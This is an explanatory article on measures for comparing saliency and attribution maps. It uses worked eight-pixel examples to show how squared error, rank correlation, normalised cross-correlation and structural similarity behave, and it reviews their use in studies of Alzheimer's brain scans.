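# Comparing saliency maps with structural similarity, earth mover's distance, cross-correlation and mutual information

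## Why comparing two saliency maps needs special measures

A saliency map is an array of scores, one for each pixel of an image. Some are attribution maps, which score how much each pixel contributed to a model's output, such as an image classifier's decision that a photograph shows a cardinal. Others are gaze predictions, which score how likely people are to look at each pixel. Both usually appear as heatmaps over the image, and researchers use much the same tools to compare maps of either kind.

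Explanation methods produce attribution maps by running an algorithm on a trained model. The simplest method computes the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the output changes as the pixel changes. Many methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations of AI models, treats saliency maps as a special case of feature attribution in which the features have spatial relations. The arrangement of pixels matters, whereas the columns of a spreadsheet could come in any order. Most of the problems with ordinary distances come from these spatial relations.

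For gaze, the reference comes from an eye tracker, which records the points where people's eyes rest. Researchers blur each point and add up the results to make a fixation map. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, used 300 photographs that 39 people had each viewed for two seconds.

### What people compare

Researchers sometimes compare one explanation with another. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a model's learned weights with random numbers and compared the attribution maps before and after. If the two maps are alike, the explanation method cannot be capturing much of what the model learned. Other researchers alter the input slightly and check that the explanation changes little. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that every formal definition of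 an explanation's sensitivity needs a measure of distance between explanations.

A second use is to compare an explanation with human gaze or annotations. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on images of birds, chest X-rays and faces using only the labels, then compared the attribution maps with eye-tracking data. The human reference can be limited. For the X-rays, it was the gaze of a single radiologist. Where no gaze data exist, researchers use outlines or boxes that annotators have drawn around objects. A match with any of these references is evidence of plausibility (the explanation fits what people find relevant), but not of faithfulness (the explanation reflects what the model used).

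The remaining comparison is with a known answer. Researchers build synthetic images in which only one part, say the petals of a flower, determines the label, and check whether the attribution map highlights that part. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that propose ways of evaluating explanations and sorted the methods into 41 groups. Evaluation against datasets with known answers is by far the largest group, with 119 references. It assumes that a model with accurate predictions uses the evidence its designers intended. A smaller group, with 12 references, avoids that assumption by explaining a model simple enough to read directly, such as a linear regression.

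### What ordinary distances miss

All these comparisons need a number for how alike two maps are. The obvious candidate is squared error: subtract one map from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences and add them up. A row of eight pixels is enough to show what goes wrong. Let the reference be G = (0,0,4,4,0,0,0,0), with all its saliency on the third and fourth pixels, and take three maps to score against it:

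- A = (0,0,0,4,4,0,0,0), a near miss, one pixel too far to the right;
- B = (0,0,0,0,0,0,4,4), a far miss at the other end of the row;
- C = (1,1,1,1,1,1,1,1), a flat map that singles out nothing.

All four rows sum to 8, so none has an advantage in total saliency. A differs from G by 4 at two pixels, so its squared error is 16 + 16 = 32. B differs by 4 at four pixels, which gives 64. C differs by 1 at six pixels and by 3 at two, which gives 6 + 18 = 24. The flat map C therefore has a lower error than A, although A is nearly right and C contains no information about where anything is.

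Other generic distances do somewhat better on this row, but not by much:

| Score against G | A (near miss) | B (far miss) | C (flat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (lower is better) | 32 | 64 | 24 |
| Sum of absolute differences (lower is better) | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| Cosine similarity (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Absolute differences rank A first. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the two maps as vectors, scores A and C equally. None of the three measures accounts for distance along the row. A map that misses by two pixels, (0,0,0,0,4,4,0,0), gets the same score as B on every line of the table, because moving the peak farther away doesn't change the score once the overlap is gone.

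The flat map wins because of what weather forecasters call the double penalty. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) explains that squared error penalizes a misplaced storm twice, once where the storm should be and once where the forecast puts it. A forecast with no storm is penalized only once. The same applies to saliency maps, where a row of eight zeros scores 32 against G, the same as the near miss.

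Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, gives the algebra. Write $s_M$ and $s_G$ for the standard deviations of a map M and the reference G, and $r$ for Pearson's correlation between them. If both have the same mean, then

$$\text{mean squared error} = s_M^2 + s_G^2 - 2\,r\,s_M s_G .$$

For a given positive $r$, this is smallest at $s_M = r\,s_G$, so unless the correlation is perfect, a map can improve its score by having less contrast than the reference. The correlation between A and G is 1/3, so A scores best with its contrast cut to a third. The resulting map, (⅔,⅔,⅔,2,2,⅔,⅔,⅔), scores 21.3, which beats even the flat map. The formula also implies, as a rule of thumb, that a map with the same spread as the reference scores worse than a flat one whenever its correlation with the reference is below one half.

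This also happens in practice. Training with squared error led GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting, to produce overly smooth forecasts. When Subich and colleagues retrained it with a loss that separates misplacement from lack of contrast, its effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km.

Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, trace the weakness to assumptions that squared error shares with all distances that add up powers of pixel differences. One is that position does not matter, so shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves the distance unchanged. Another is that the sign of an error does not matter. They added a constant to every pixel in one copy of a photograph, and randomly added or subtracted the same constant at each pixel in another. Both copies had a mean squared error of 400, but only the second looked badly damaged. In a series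 of distorted portraits of Einstein, a blurred version scored 308 and a version shifted slightly sideways scored 871, though the shift did little visible harm. These examples rely on judgements about how photographs look, and users of saliency maps may care about something else, but the shuffling result is arithmetic and applies to any array.

Squared error is also sensitive to scale. Doubling G gives (0,0,8,8,0,0,0,0), which has the same pattern and peaks in the same place, yet its squared error against G is 32, no better than the near miss. This makes squared error unsuitable for comparing attribution maps unless they are rescaled first, because different explanation methods produce scores in quite different ranges.

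Real maps are also mostly empty background. If we add another 792 zeros to the end of the row, the mean squared error of A falls from 4 to 0.04 and that of B from 8 to 0.08, although neither map has improved. A flat map with the same total saliency now has a summed squared error of 31.92, so close to A's 32 that the measure barely separates them. Measures that first divide pixels into salient and non-salient can do even worse. B agrees with G on 796 of the 800 pixels, an accuracy of 99.5%, but shares no salient pixel with it.

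### What rank correlation keeps and loses

Some researchers avoid the problem of scale by comparing ranks. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each pixel's value with its position in the order from lowest to highest, then computes Pearson's correlation on those positions. Doubling every value in a map doesn't change the ranks, nor does any other change that keeps the order. The usual reason for comparing ranks, given in *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023), is that people may care more about which features an explanation ranks highest than about the exact values.

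On the eight-pixel row, A has a rank correlation of 1/3 and B has −1/3. C has no score because its pixels all tie. The two-pixel miss again gets the same score as B, so rank correlation, like squared error, does not account for distance.

Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between values, which can be misleading when most of the image is empty. Suppose two eight-pixel maps both have 4 and 5 on the third and fourth pixels. On the other six pixels, one map has faint noise that rises from 0.01 to 0.06, and the other has the same noise in falling order. The two heatmaps would look identical, and their squared error is 0.007, but their rank correlation is only 0.17 because six of the eight ranks come from the noise. In a real attribution map, where thousands of background pixels have scores close to zero, much of the rank correlation may come from pixels that nobody would look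 at.

### Choices made before any measure

Researchers have to decide how to process the raw maps before applying any measure, and these decisions can matter as much as the choice of measure.

The result of comparing two attribution maps can depend on how negative values are handled. Suppose one map is (0,0,4,4,0,0,−4,−4), with evidence for the class in the middle and evidence against it at the right, and a second map is its exact opposite. With signs kept, the squared error between them is 256 and they are perfectly anticorrelated. Taking absolute values makes them identical. Setting negative values to zero turns the first map into G and the second into B, with a squared error of 64. None of these treatments is wrong in itself. Absolute values suit a study of which pixels mattered at all, while signed values are better for studying whether those pixels counted for or against the class. Adebayo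 and colleagues computed rank correlation both ways in their randomisation test, and for some methods the results were very different. Stefani and colleagues set negative values to zero, reasoning that gaze has no counterpart to evidence against a class, and they acknowledge that this discards part of the explanation.

The next step is scaling. One common option stretches each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Another divides each map by its total, so that it sums to 1 and can be treated as a probability distribution. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes dividing by the total before applying any of the similarity measures it lists for images. Stefani and colleagues stretch first and then divide. Stretching can turn slight differences within a map into extreme ones. For example, the almost flat map (1,1,1.1,1.1,1,1,1,1), rescaled to G's total of 8, has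 a squared error against G of about 23, close to that of C. If it is stretched first, it becomes (0,0,1,1,0,0,0,0), which matches G perfectly after rescaling. Stretching a completely flat map would mean dividing zero by zero.

Rescaling can also remove a property that an explanation method guarantees. Integrated gradients, for example, produces scores that add up to the model's output. Adebayo and colleagues scaled their maps to run from −1 to 1 and noted that this hides that property. They argued that the loss would not affect how people perceive the maps, which is reasonable for a study of visual similarity. The loss would matter more to someone who wanted to know how much of the output each region accounts for.

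Blurring the eight-pixel row changes which map scores best. If each pixel is replaced by half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, with the end pixels repeated at the border, G becomes (0,1,3,3,1,0,0,0), A becomes (0,0,1,3,3,1,0,0) and C does not change. The squared errors against the blurred G are now 10 for A, 46 for B and 12 for C, so A, the near miss, has the lowest error. Forecasters also average over a neighbourhood before they compare. This reduces the double penalty but does not remove it. Antonio found that two such neighbourhood scores still favour forecasts that are too uniform.

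Turning recorded gaze points into a continuous map requires some blur. Bylinskii and colleagues followed the common practice of using a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle, about 35 pixels in their set-up. This roughly matches the part of the image a viewer sees sharply and allows for eye-tracker error. Some groups tune the width on data instead. Histogram intersection (SIM), which adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel, is especially sensitive to the width. Even a prediction centred on the right spot reaches the top score only if its blur matches that of the fixation map.

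Low resolution affects a saliency map in the same way as unintended blur. In the study by Stefani and colleagues, the convolutional network received images of 448 × 448 pixels, but the layer behind its attribution maps has only 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. Interpolation fills in the values between cells. Such a map cannot match fine details in the reference, even if the model located them accurately.

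Bylinskii and colleagues observed that different measures rank gaze models much more similarly once the models have been tuned for blur, scale and people's tendency to look at the centre of an image. So a fair amount of the difference between the rankings comes from how the models were prepared.

### The measures in use

Dembinsky and colleagues list the measures researchers use to compare attributions: generic distances such as squared error and cosine distance, rank correlations, and scores such as accuracy that apply once a threshold has made the map binary. They also name four specialised measures for saliency maps. Normalised cross-correlation (NCC) measures how closely the two maps rise and fall together. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares them window by window. Earth mover's distance (EMD) is the smallest total of saliency moved times distance moved that turns one map into the other.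 Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing a pixel's value in one map reduces uncertainty about its value in the other.

The review cites five papers for SSIM, two each for EMD and NCC, and one for MI. These counts understate actual use because the review included only papers that propose evaluation methods, not those that just apply them. It does not rank the four measures or say when to prefer one, and current practice is mixed. *Enhancing Vision Transformer Explainability Using Artificial Astrocytes* (2025) compares explanations with human references using rank correlation, an overlap score and SSIM. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023), which works with known answers, uses EMD and histogram intersection. *Perception-Augmented Databases for Effective Visual Analytics* (2025) uses SSIM as its main measure, alongside correlation, histogram intersection and EMD.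 Its stated reason for choosing SSIM, that software stores saliency maps as images, has more to do with file formats than with saliency.

The choice of measure can decide the result. On chest X-rays, Stefani and colleagues found that the attribution maps of one model, built on the Mamba architecture, scored 0.82 out of 1 against the radiologist's gaze on a measure of overlap between distributions, while Pearson's correlation for the same maps was −0.01. They interpret this as the model relying on the right region but with the wrong emphasis inside it. That seems doubtful, because if both maps were confined to the same small region, the empty background they share would by itself push the correlation well above zero. The scores fit at least as well with two maps that each spread thinly over most of the X-ray, which would be much weaker evidence that the model relies on the areas a radiologist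 looks at.

Not all of the specialised measures take account of position. If we shuffle the pixels of both maps in the same way, as Wang and Bovik did with photographs, EMD will generally change because the distances between pixels change, and SSIM will generally change because its windows contain different pixels. MI stays exactly the same, and so does NCC as long as it is computed without shifting either map.

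## Normalised cross-correlation: do the two maps rise and fall together?

Normalised cross-correlation (NCC) removes squared error's dependence on scale, and with it the flat map's advantage. It starts from covariance. For maps M and G with $n$ pixels and average values $\bar M$ and $\bar G$,

$$\operatorname{cov}(M,G)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (M_i-\bar M)(G_i-\bar G).$$

A pixel adds to the sum if both maps are above their own average there, or both below, and subtracts from it if they are on opposite sides. All the maps in the eight-pixel example have an average of 1. When we compare A with G, the one bright pixel they share contributes 3 × 3 = 9, the two pixels that are bright in only one map contribute −3 each, and the five pixels that are dark in both contribute 1 each. The total is 8, and dividing by the eight pixels gives a covariance of 1. Shared background also raises the covariance, though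 each background pixel adds much less than a shared peak.

Covariance grows with contrast, so doubling a map doubles it. Dividing by the two standard deviations removes this effect and gives Pearson's correlation coefficient (CC):

$$\mathrm{CC}(M,G)=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(M,G)}{s_M\,s_G}.$$

Normalised cross-correlation (CC) is the $r$ in the formula for mean squared error, and it runs from −1 to 1. A, B and G each have a variance of 3, so a map's CC with G is their covariance divided by 3. The covariance is 1 for A and −1 for B, which gives scores of 1/3 and −1/3. C has a standard deviation of zero, so its CC is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Bylinskii and colleagues list a CC of 0 for a uniform map, which is a reasonable convention because a flat map's covariance with anything is 0.

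Like CC, structural similarity uses covariance, but computes it within small windows. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), a common score for gaze predictions, is nearly the same calculation as CC, but uses individual gaze points instead of a blurred fixation map.

### One name for three calculations

"NCC" can mean CC itself, cosine similarity, or the highest value found while sliding one map across the other. The code in xcdskd's *The Normalized Cross Correlation Coefficient*, a software guide, subtracts the means and shifts neither map, so its result is CC. Cosine similarity leaves out the subtraction:

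$$\cos(M,G)=\frac{\sum_i M_i G_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i M_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i G_i^2}}.$$

Intel's image-processing library offers "normalised" and "coefficient" versions as separate settings of one function, and only the "coefficient" version subtracts the means. Pandora, a program that matches pairs of stereo images, uses the longer name "zero mean normalized cross correlation", which avoids the ambiguity.

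Sliding comes from template matching, where the task is to find a small picture inside a larger one. A program moves the picture across the image and records the correlation at every position. For two rows of real numbers $a$ and $v$, NumPy, a numerical library, defines the unnormalised version at shift $k$ as

$$c_k=\sum_n a_{n+k}\,v_n .$$

With A as $a$ and G as $v$, this gives 16 with no shift, 32 at a shift of one pixel, 16 at two pixels and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by 32, the product of the two square roots in the cosine formula, makes the peak 1. B reaches the same peak at a shift of four pixels. The table uses circular shifts, so pixels that leave one end of the row re-enter at the other.

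| Score against G | A (near miss) | B (far miss) | C (flat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.33 | −0.33 | undefined |
| Cosine similarity | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Highest CC over all circular shifts | 1 | 1 | undefined |

The highest score over all shifts doesn't depend on how far a map is displaced, so it is a poor test of whether the map points to the right place. The shift that gives this score does measure the displacement (one pixel for A, four for B), so anyone who uses the search should report both. Another option is to limit the search to, for example, one pixel either way, in which case A still scores 1 and B goes back to −0.33. But someone has to choose the limit, and a single shift can't correct a map in which one peak has moved left and another right.

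### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Suppose we replace $M$ with $aM+b$, where $a$ is positive. The average becomes $a\bar M+b$, so each pixel's deviation from the average becomes $a(M_i-\bar M)$ and $b$ disappears. The covariance and the standard deviation of $M$ are both multiplied by $a$, which cancels in the ratio, so CC doesn't change. A negative $a$ would flip the sign of CC but not change its magnitude.

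Rescaling a map to run from 0 to 1 or dividing it by its total does not change CC, because both operations are linear. Taking absolute values or setting negative scores to zero is not linear and can change CC greatly.

Cosine similarity also ignores multiplication, but it changes when a constant is added. If we add 10 to every pixel of every map in the example, the CCs stay the same, but the cosine similarities become 0.984 for A, 0.968 for B and 0.988 for C. The shared background makes all the maps look alike, and the flat map, C, scores highest again.

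CC doesn't change when a map is multiplied by a positive number or has a constant added to it, so it can't distinguish a strong signal from a weak one with the same shape. For example, the almost flat map (1,1,1.1,1.1,1,1,1,1) has a CC of 1 with G, because it is G multiplied by 0.025 with 1 added.

CC is also still a form of squared error. If we rescale both maps to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean squared error between them is exactly 2 − 2 × CC. The flat map can no longer get the best score, but hedging can still raise a map's score. For example, blurring A as in the earlier example, while leaving G sharp, raises its CC from 0.33 to 0.47.

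### Misses, false alarms and very bright pixels

Swapping M and G doesn't change the formula, so in this sense CC penalises misses and false alarms equally. For example, the map W = (0,0,4,4,4,4,0,0) is wider than G. G misses two salient pixels if W is the reference, and W has two false alarms if G is the reference, but CC is 0.58 either way. As Bylinskii and colleagues point out, you therefore can't tell from a low CC which kind of error caused it.

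Although CC is symmetric, removing a bright pixel can lower it more than adding one. Removing one of G's two bright pixels gives a CC of 0.65 with the original, while adding a third next to them gives 0.75. Removal has the larger effect because it changes the salient area by a factor of 2, while addition changes it by a factor of 1.5.

A few very bright pixels can outweigh all the others, because CC multiplies deviations together. Setting the first pixel to 40 in both G and B raises their CC from −0.33 to 0.98, although the rest of the two maps still disagrees completely. Conversely, changing only the last pixel of a copy of G to 40 lowers its CC with G to −0.09. Rank correlation limits this influence but is more sensitive to faint background noise.

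CC also does not depend on distance once two maps stop overlapping. For maps without negative values, every product $M_iG_i$ is then zero and the covariance is $-\bar M\bar G$, wherever the peaks are. The two-pixel miss, (0,0,0,0,4,4,0,0), scores −0.33, the same as B. Bylinskii and colleagues give the score of non-overlapping maps as zero, which is right for histogram intersection but only approximately right for CC, and only when most of the image is empty.

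The amount of empty space affects other scores too. Adding 792 zeros to the row raises B's CC to −0.003 and A's to 0.50, so CCs from differently cropped images are not directly comparable.

Blurring both maps first makes CC somewhat sensitive to distance. With the same blur as before, the CC is 0.58 for the one-pixel miss, −0.17 for the two-pixel miss and −0.54 for B. The blur must be wide enough for the displaced peaks to overlap, so its width determines how large a miss can be and still receive partial credit.

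### Scoring maps of Alzheimer's disease

Researchers in medical imaging have used NCC to check whether attribution maps show how a disease affects an individual brain. In *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*, Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017) studied Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, which sometimes leads to Alzheimer's. Their method, VA-GAN, trains a network to produce a map that can be added to an Alzheimer's patient's scan to make it look like a scan of someone with mild cognitive impairment. A second network is trained to distinguish the altered scans from real ones, which keeps the changes realistic.

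They first tested the method on 10,000 synthetic images. Half contained only blurred noise, and the other half also had two squares, one in the centre and one at either the lower right or the upper left. VA-GAN's maps had an average NCC of 0.94 with the true maps of the squares. Class activation mapping, which reads a coarse map from a classifier's last layers, scored 0.48. Two gradient-based methods, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, scored 0.36 and 0.14.

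The gradient-based methods mostly marked the edges of the central square. If the two squares are the same size, a map that filled in only the central one would score at most 0.71, so missing the second square explains only part of the shortfall. A low score also doesn't show that these maps were wrong about the classifier. The central square is enough to identify the class, and if the classifier used nothing else, a faithful map should leave the other square out. NCC measured how completely each map showed the simulated disease, which was what Baumgartner and colleagues wanted to know, but not how faithfully it showed what the classifier used.

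For real brains, the reference came from patients who had scans before and after their mild impairment progressed to Alzheimer's disease. The researchers aligned each patient's two scans by rotating and moving them, then subtracted one from the other. They excluded pairs from scanners with different magnet strengths, which left 50 patients. VA-GAN scored 0.27, and the other methods scored between 0.05 and 0.13.

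Baumgartner and colleagues warn that it is hard to draw conclusions from these figures, because the subtraction also picks up ageing, alignment errors and differences in image intensity. Such noise limits how high CC can be. If half the variance in the reference were noise unrelated to the disease, even a perfect map of the disease's effects would score only 0.71.

Bass, da Silva and colleagues (2020), in *ICAM*, ran a similar test. Their network encodes what the two groups of scans have in common separately from what distinguishes them, so it can translate a scan in either direction. The reference was again the difference between two scans, this time for 61 patients, and the researchers masked the maps so that only brain tissue counted. Their scores were far higher:

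| Method | NCC in the 2017 test | NCC in the 2020 test, Alzheimer's to mild impairment | NCC in the 2020 test, mild impairment to Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| VA-GAN | 0.27 | 0.65 | not applicable |
| ICAM | not tested | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Guided backpropagation's NCC score rose tenfold between the two studies, although the method had not improved. Bass and colleagues suggest that their VA-GAN maps differ from the originals because they used scans from only one strength of magnet, trained on fewer scans (931, against 3,719 in the 2017 study) and prepared the scans slightly differently. Cleaner scans might raise the scores, but a smaller training set would more likely lower them. Much of the change probably came from how the two groups computed NCC.

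Baumgartner and colleagues took absolute values for the gradient-based methods, whereas Bass and colleagues did so for every method. Gradient-based methods do not necessarily get the direction of a change right, but taking absolute values could have hurt their scores badly if the reference kept its signs. For example, the map (0,0,4,4,0,0,4,4) marks the same pixels as the reference (0,0,4,4,0,0,−4,−4), yet their CC is 0.

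When maps contain absolute values, it matters which kind of NCC a paper uses, but neither paper gives the formula in its main text. The absolute values of two unrelated Gaussian noise maps have a CC close to 0 but a cosine similarity of 2/π, or about 0.64, which is close to the best scores in the table. This doesn't prove that Bass and colleagues used cosine similarity, but without the formula, a score of 0.65 is not good evidence of close agreement. Their other experiment, on brain slices with simulated lesions, adds to the doubt. They knew the right answer exactly, and ICAM scored only 0.44 when removing lesions and 0.33 when adding them.

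The ranking within the 2020 test is more informative than the absolute scores, but the test favoured the two generative methods, ICAM and VA-GAN. Bass and colleagues chose the versions of these two with the best NCC on validation data, but chose the classifier behind the other methods by its accuracy. ICAM's lead over VA-GAN is 0.03, while the standard deviations across patients are 0.10 and 0.14, so a patient-by-patient comparison would be needed to tell whether the lead is real. The scores also depend on the network that a method explains. Guided backpropagation's NCC fell from 0.54 to 0.30 when Bass and colleagues applied it to ICAM's own encoder.

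The follow-up *ICAM-reg* (Bass, da Silva and colleagues, 2021) shows what NCC can miss. It extended the network to predict continuous quantities such as a cognitive test score. On the same Alzheimer's test, the new version scored 0.655 in the one direction VA-GAN can handle, practically tied with VA-GAN's 0.653, and 0.611 in the other.

The researchers also used ICAM and VA-GAN to make brain scans of older people from the UK Biobank look younger, then ran a separately trained classifier on the results. It labelled 82% of ICAM's scans as young, but only 12% of VA-GAN's, compared with 94% of real scans of younger people. This was a different dataset, so the results don't contradict the near tie on NCC. But NCC could not have detected such a difference, because dividing an attribution map by ten leaves its NCC unchanged, even if the change to the scan becomes too weak to matter. Baumgartner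 and colleagues had counted this insensitivity to magnitude as an advantage.

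## Structural similarity: comparing maps window by window

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed structural similarity (SSIM) to predict how people would rate distorted photographs. They assumed that human vision is adapted to extract structure, so a distortion that leaves the structure intact should do little harm to perceived quality. To demonstrate this, they distorted a photograph of boats in several ways, each with a mean squared error of about 210. A copy with stretched contrast scored 0.92 on SSIM, where 1 means identical. A blurred copy looked much worse and scored 0.71, even though its squared error was about the same.

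Wang and colleagues tested SSIM on 344 compressed versions of 29 photographs. Between 13 and 25 people, mostly male college students, rated each image on a scale from bad to excellent. After the researchers fitted a curve from scores to ratings, SSIM had a correlation of 0.967 with the average ratings, compared with 0.905 for a logarithmic form of squared error.

This is good evidence about compressed photographs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested SSIM on 3,000 images with 24 kinds of distortion. SSIM's correlation with human scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the software. Neither study included saliency maps. Wang and colleagues suggested that SSIM could compare any two signals because it is symmetric, but many poor measures are symmetric too.

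### The formula

SSIM multiplies three terms. For the same window in two maps M and G, with means $\bar M$ and $\bar G$ and standard deviations $s_M$ and $s_G$, they are

$$\text{luminance}=\frac{2\bar M\bar G+C_1}{\bar M^2+\bar G^2+C_1},$$

$$\text{contrast}=\frac{2s_Ms_G+C_2}{s_M^2+s_G^2+C_2},$$

$$\text{structure}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(M,G)+C_3}{s_Ms_G+C_3}.$$

The luminance term is 1 if the two windows have the same mean, and the contrast term is 1 if they have the same standard deviation. The structure term is the correlation coefficient (CC) with a constant added to the top and bottom. Wang and colleagues set $C_3=C_2/2$, which merges the last two terms:

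$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\bar M\bar G+C_1)\,(2\operatorname{cov}(M,G)+C_2)}{(\bar M^2+\bar G^2+C_1)\,(s_M^2+s_G^2+C_2)}.$$

The constants $C_1=(0.01L)^2$ and $C_2=(0.03L)^2$ prevent division by zero, where $L$ is the data range (255 for 8-bit images). Wang and colleagues call the values 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" and found that changing them made little difference in their experiments. Omitting the constants made a large difference. An earlier version with no constants and a plain square window reached a correlation of only 0.866 with the human ratings, lower than the correlation for squared error, and they blamed its instability in nearly flat regions. Most of a typical saliency map is nearly flat, so the constants matter even more for saliency maps.

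The standard window is 11 × 11 pixels, weighted by a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. It moves across the image one pixel at a time, and the final score, often called mean SSIM, is the average of the scores at all positions. Wang and colleagues chose local windows because image content and distortions vary from place to place, and because the eye sees only a small area sharply at any moment.

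### When SSIM equals correlation

We can treat the whole eight-pixel row as one window and make the constants negligible. All the maps have the same mean, so the luminance term is 1. A, B and G also have the same variance, so the rest of the formula reduces to the CC, which is 0.33 for A and −0.33 for B. C has no covariance with G, so it scores 0, whereas its CC was undefined.

SSIM is the CC multiplied by two penalties, a luminance term for differing means and a contrast term for differing variances, so it equals the CC when both match. Doubling G leaves its CC with the original at 1, but the luminance and contrast terms are each 0.8, so SSIM is 0.64. The almost flat map (1,1,1.1,1.1,1,1,1,1) also has a CC of 1 with G, but its SSIM is only 0.05. SSIM is therefore more useful than CC for detecting that a map has the right shape but hardly any contrast. This sensitivity to scale is a disadvantage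 if the scale of the scores is arbitrary, as it often is when two explanation methods produce them.

SSIM is also closely related to squared error. With equal means and negligible constants,

$$1-\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{s_M^2+s_G^2}.$$

Squared error favors low-contrast maps. SSIM avoids this by dividing by the variances, so for any positive CC it is highest when the two maps have equal contrast. Blurring can still raise SSIM by making a displaced peak overlap the reference. For example, blurring A as before, with G left sharp, raises A's single-window SSIM from 0.33 to 0.44.

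*Understanding SSIM* (2020) describes tests that compared SSIM without its constants to squared error in the same local windows. Across a range of images, one measure explained at least 93% of the variation in the other. So much of the practical difference between SSIM and ordinary squared error may come from the choice of windows and constants.

### What smaller windows change

Smaller windows make the score depend on the arrangement of pixels, but not always helpfully. The table gives SSIM against G for three window widths, with equal weights inside the window and negligible constants. The two-pixel miss is (0,0,0,0,4,4,0,0), and the blank map is all zeros.

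| Window width | A (near miss) | Two-pixel miss | B (far miss) | C (flat) | Blank map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole row | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 pixels | 0.25 | −0.49 | −0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 pixels | 0.22 | −0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

With the smaller windows, the two-pixel miss scores lower than the far miss. Some windows contain parts of both peaks in different places, which gives a negative covariance. When the peaks are farther apart, a three-pixel window contains at most one of them and scores 0. Beyond the first pixel, SSIM therefore increases with distance when it should decrease.

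Local windows limit the influence of very bright pixels. Setting the first pixel to 40 in both G and B brought their CC close to 1, but it raises SSIM with three-pixel windows only from 0 to 0.17, because just one of the six windows contains that pixel.

Some researchers use a single window for the whole image and call the result SSIM. *ReDiff* (2026), a paper on MRI synthesis, does this and notes that a global window is more sensitive to overall brightness and contrast and less sensitive to local texture. *A Validation Framework for Quantum Simulation of Spin Dynamics* (2026) warns that the choice of window determines what counts as structural agreement, and that no universal threshold separates good scores from bad. The definition of SSIM in a paper is therefore incomplete without the window size.

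### Empty windows score 1

In the last row of the table, the blank map scores higher than the near miss because two empty windows are identical, and identical windows score exactly 1. Matching windows in saliency maps may only mean that both maps are empty there, whereas in a photograph they are evidence that the copy is good.

If a fraction $e$ of the windows is empty in both maps and the rest have an average score of $q$, then

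$$\text{mean SSIM}=e+(1-e)\,q.$$

If 90% of the windows are empty in both maps and the rest score 0, mean SSIM is 0.9. A score of 0.95 with the same share of empty windows means the other windows average only 0.5. With three-pixel windows, adding 792 zeros to the end of the eight-pixel row brings A's score to 0.994, B's to 0.990 and the blank map's to 0.995. All three scores look excellent, and the blank map still scores higher than the near miss.

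This may help explain a complaint that *CSIM* (2024) repeats from work on medical images, that SSIM gives high scores to misaligned images, since medical scans often have large black borders.

One remedy is to leave out windows that are empty in both maps. In the three-pixel example, A, the near miss, then scores 0.06 and B, C and the blank map score 0, so A ranks first again, but only narrowly. Wang and colleagues allowed for a weighted average that gives some regions more influence, but they used equal weights. Weighting by the reference alone would be risky, because a false alarm where the reference is empty would not lower the score.

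The background must be truly empty to get this bonus. For uniform windows, only the luminance term matters, and it is very sensitive near zero. On a scale from 0 to 255, a black window scores 0.62 against a window of brightness 2, and less than 0.01 against one of brightness 26. *Understanding SSIM* uses comparisons like these to argue that the luminance term does not match human vision, since people can hardly see the difference between 0 and 2. Because of this sensitivity, a faint uniform haze in a saliency map, at a tenth of the maximum score, can lower the background's contribution from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

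Adding the same background to both maps has the opposite effect. If we add 10 to every pixel in the example, the luminance term is close to 1 everywhere. With three-pixel windows, the flat map C's score rises from 0 to 0.33, above A's score of 0.25. *MicroSSIM* (2024) describes a similar problem in microscopy, where the nonzero background of images raised SSIM, so the researchers subtracted it before comparing them. Stretching each saliency map so that its minimum is 0 removes the background in much the same way.

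### Data range, signs and colour

Because the constants grow with the square of the data range $L$, a range that is too large can give any two maps a score near 1. Suppose we blur a single gaze point with a standard deviation of 35 pixels and scale the map to sum to 1. Its highest value is about 0.00013. If the software uses a range of 1, $C_1$ is 0.0001 and $C_2$ is 0.0009, thousands of times larger than the squared values in the map. Two such maps score above 0.999 wherever their peaks are, and a blank map scores above 0.999 against either of them.

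Software defaults make this mistake easy. Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity and quality metrics for MR image-to-image translation*, discuss how to choose the range for images with decimal values. In their 2024 preprint, they note that scikit-image, a popular Python library, assumed a range of 2 for such images. They advise using at least the joint range of the two images, from the lowest value in either to the highest in either, because using the range of only one can change the score when the images swap places. A range taken from the whole dataset also stays the same from image to image. Outliers can distort either range. One pixel ten times brighter than the rest multiplies the constants by about 100, which pushes the score of every faint region towards 1.

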